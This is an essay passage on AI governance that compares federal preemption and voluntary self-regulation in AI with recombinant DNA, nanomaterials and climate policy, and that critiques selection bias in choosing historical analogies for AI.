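The politics of overriding state and local rules has hardly changed. In 1977 universities wanted a federal law that would override city councils. Thirty years later, companies in USCAP hoped for one that would override state climate schemes, and in 2026 such preemption was a condition of the Great American AI Act. The conflict recurs because a national rule saves a company trouble only if it replaces the local ones, while campaigners who have won a local rule don't want to trade it for a national one that might be weaker.

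The experience of the 1970s mildly supports local rules. Cambridge's citizen board met in public twice a week throughout autumn 1976 and called for a local biohazards committee and inspections that went beyond federal requirements. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that such local regulations enabled the commercial biotechnology industry around Boston to operate. Aidinoff and Kaiser also credit the long public debate with building trust.

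A company with a laboratory in Cambridge had to follow Cambridge's rules for that laboratory, but an AI developer offers the same model in every state and could face fifty sets of rules for it. The industry's complaint about conflicting laws is therefore stronger for AI than it was for recombinant DNA. In practice the problem has been smaller, because few states have passed laws on frontier models.

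Voluntary rules are also being used to prevent compulsory ones in AI, as they were in earlier cases. Many of the scientists at Asilomar wanted to avoid outside regulation, and Grace counts avoiding it among their successes, though she leaves open whether it was good for everyone else. She also found that companies followed the Guidelines more rigorously than most academic laboratories, although they didn't have to. Companies had more money for safety and were under social pressure. While Congress was considering bills, they also had good reason to show that a law was unnecessary. The EPA's voluntary scheme for nanomaterials had no serious threat of compulsory rules behind it, and few companies took part. This suggests that the White House accord of September 2026 will work best while Congress still looks capable of passing something stronger.

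Not everyone thinks the voluntary approach worked even in the 1970s. *Scientific slop*, a paper about AI-generated research, argues that the Asilomar conference succeeded in words only, because scientists abandoned most of its restrictions within a decade as competition increased. The dates are about right, but the explanation is incomplete because the NIH had good evidence by then that the most common experiments were safe. Hurlbut (2025) makes a more lasting criticism in *Taking responsibility*. He thinks self-regulation protects scientists' freedom for a while but eventually makes the public distrust them. Berg told Grace that openness about the risks had won scientists a great deal of trust, though he and Hurlbut could both be right about different decades.

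### Three cases chosen because they faded

Attention faded in all three earlier surges, and people often cite this when they ask whether attention to AI will last. But people chose these three because attention faded, so they cannot show how often surges fade. Suppose there were sixty surges of concern about technology in the past fifty years. Somebody looking for faded surges could find three examples like these whether fifty of the sixty had faded or only ten.

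Choosing only successes creates the opposite problem. The Second Thoughts post recommends learning from campaigns that worked, such as those to protect the ozone layer and to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. As Vermeer acknowledges, he chose his four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI. That was a sensible way to join an existing debate, but it favours episodes that people remember over alarms that came to nothing, which are unlikely to have famous advocates today.

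A fair sample would define a surge without regard to how it ended. A researcher could take every technology whose risks received at least three times the usual number of parliamentary or congressional hearings within three years, in a fixed group of countries between 1970 and 2015. The list would probably include GM crops and ozone-depleting chemicals, which led to lasting rules, and encryption, where the controls collapsed. It should also include forgotten surges. To learn how often experts fail to get attention, the researcher would need a separate list of warnings that politicians ignored.

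Each case would also need the same follow-up period, because the result depends on when the follow-up ends. Climate policy in Congress looked like a failure in 2010 and a success in 2022, and by 2025 Congress was cutting it back. Peters and Hogwood came closest to this kind of study by counting every federal body they could find, but their count missed any surge that created no new body.

Even a complete list of past surges would not give fully independent cases, because people learn from earlier episodes. Nanotechnology's supporters were trying to avoid what had happened to GM crops, and the Future of Life Institute deliberately reused Asilomar's setting. If later campaigners avoid old mistakes, or repeat a method that no longer works, the rate at which earlier surges faded may not apply to theirs.

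Small and biased samples still have uses. Grace points out that one data point may be valuable when there are few others, and the 1974 pause is enough to refute the claim that scientists will never delay their own work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. It concluded that analogies can help even when two technologies differ greatly, for example by warning of approaches that failed or by making radical proposals easier to consider. Unlike these uses, forecasting requires typical cases. The AI surge itself can't yet be included in a fair sample, since only three years have passed since Bletchley and attention has already fallen and returned once.
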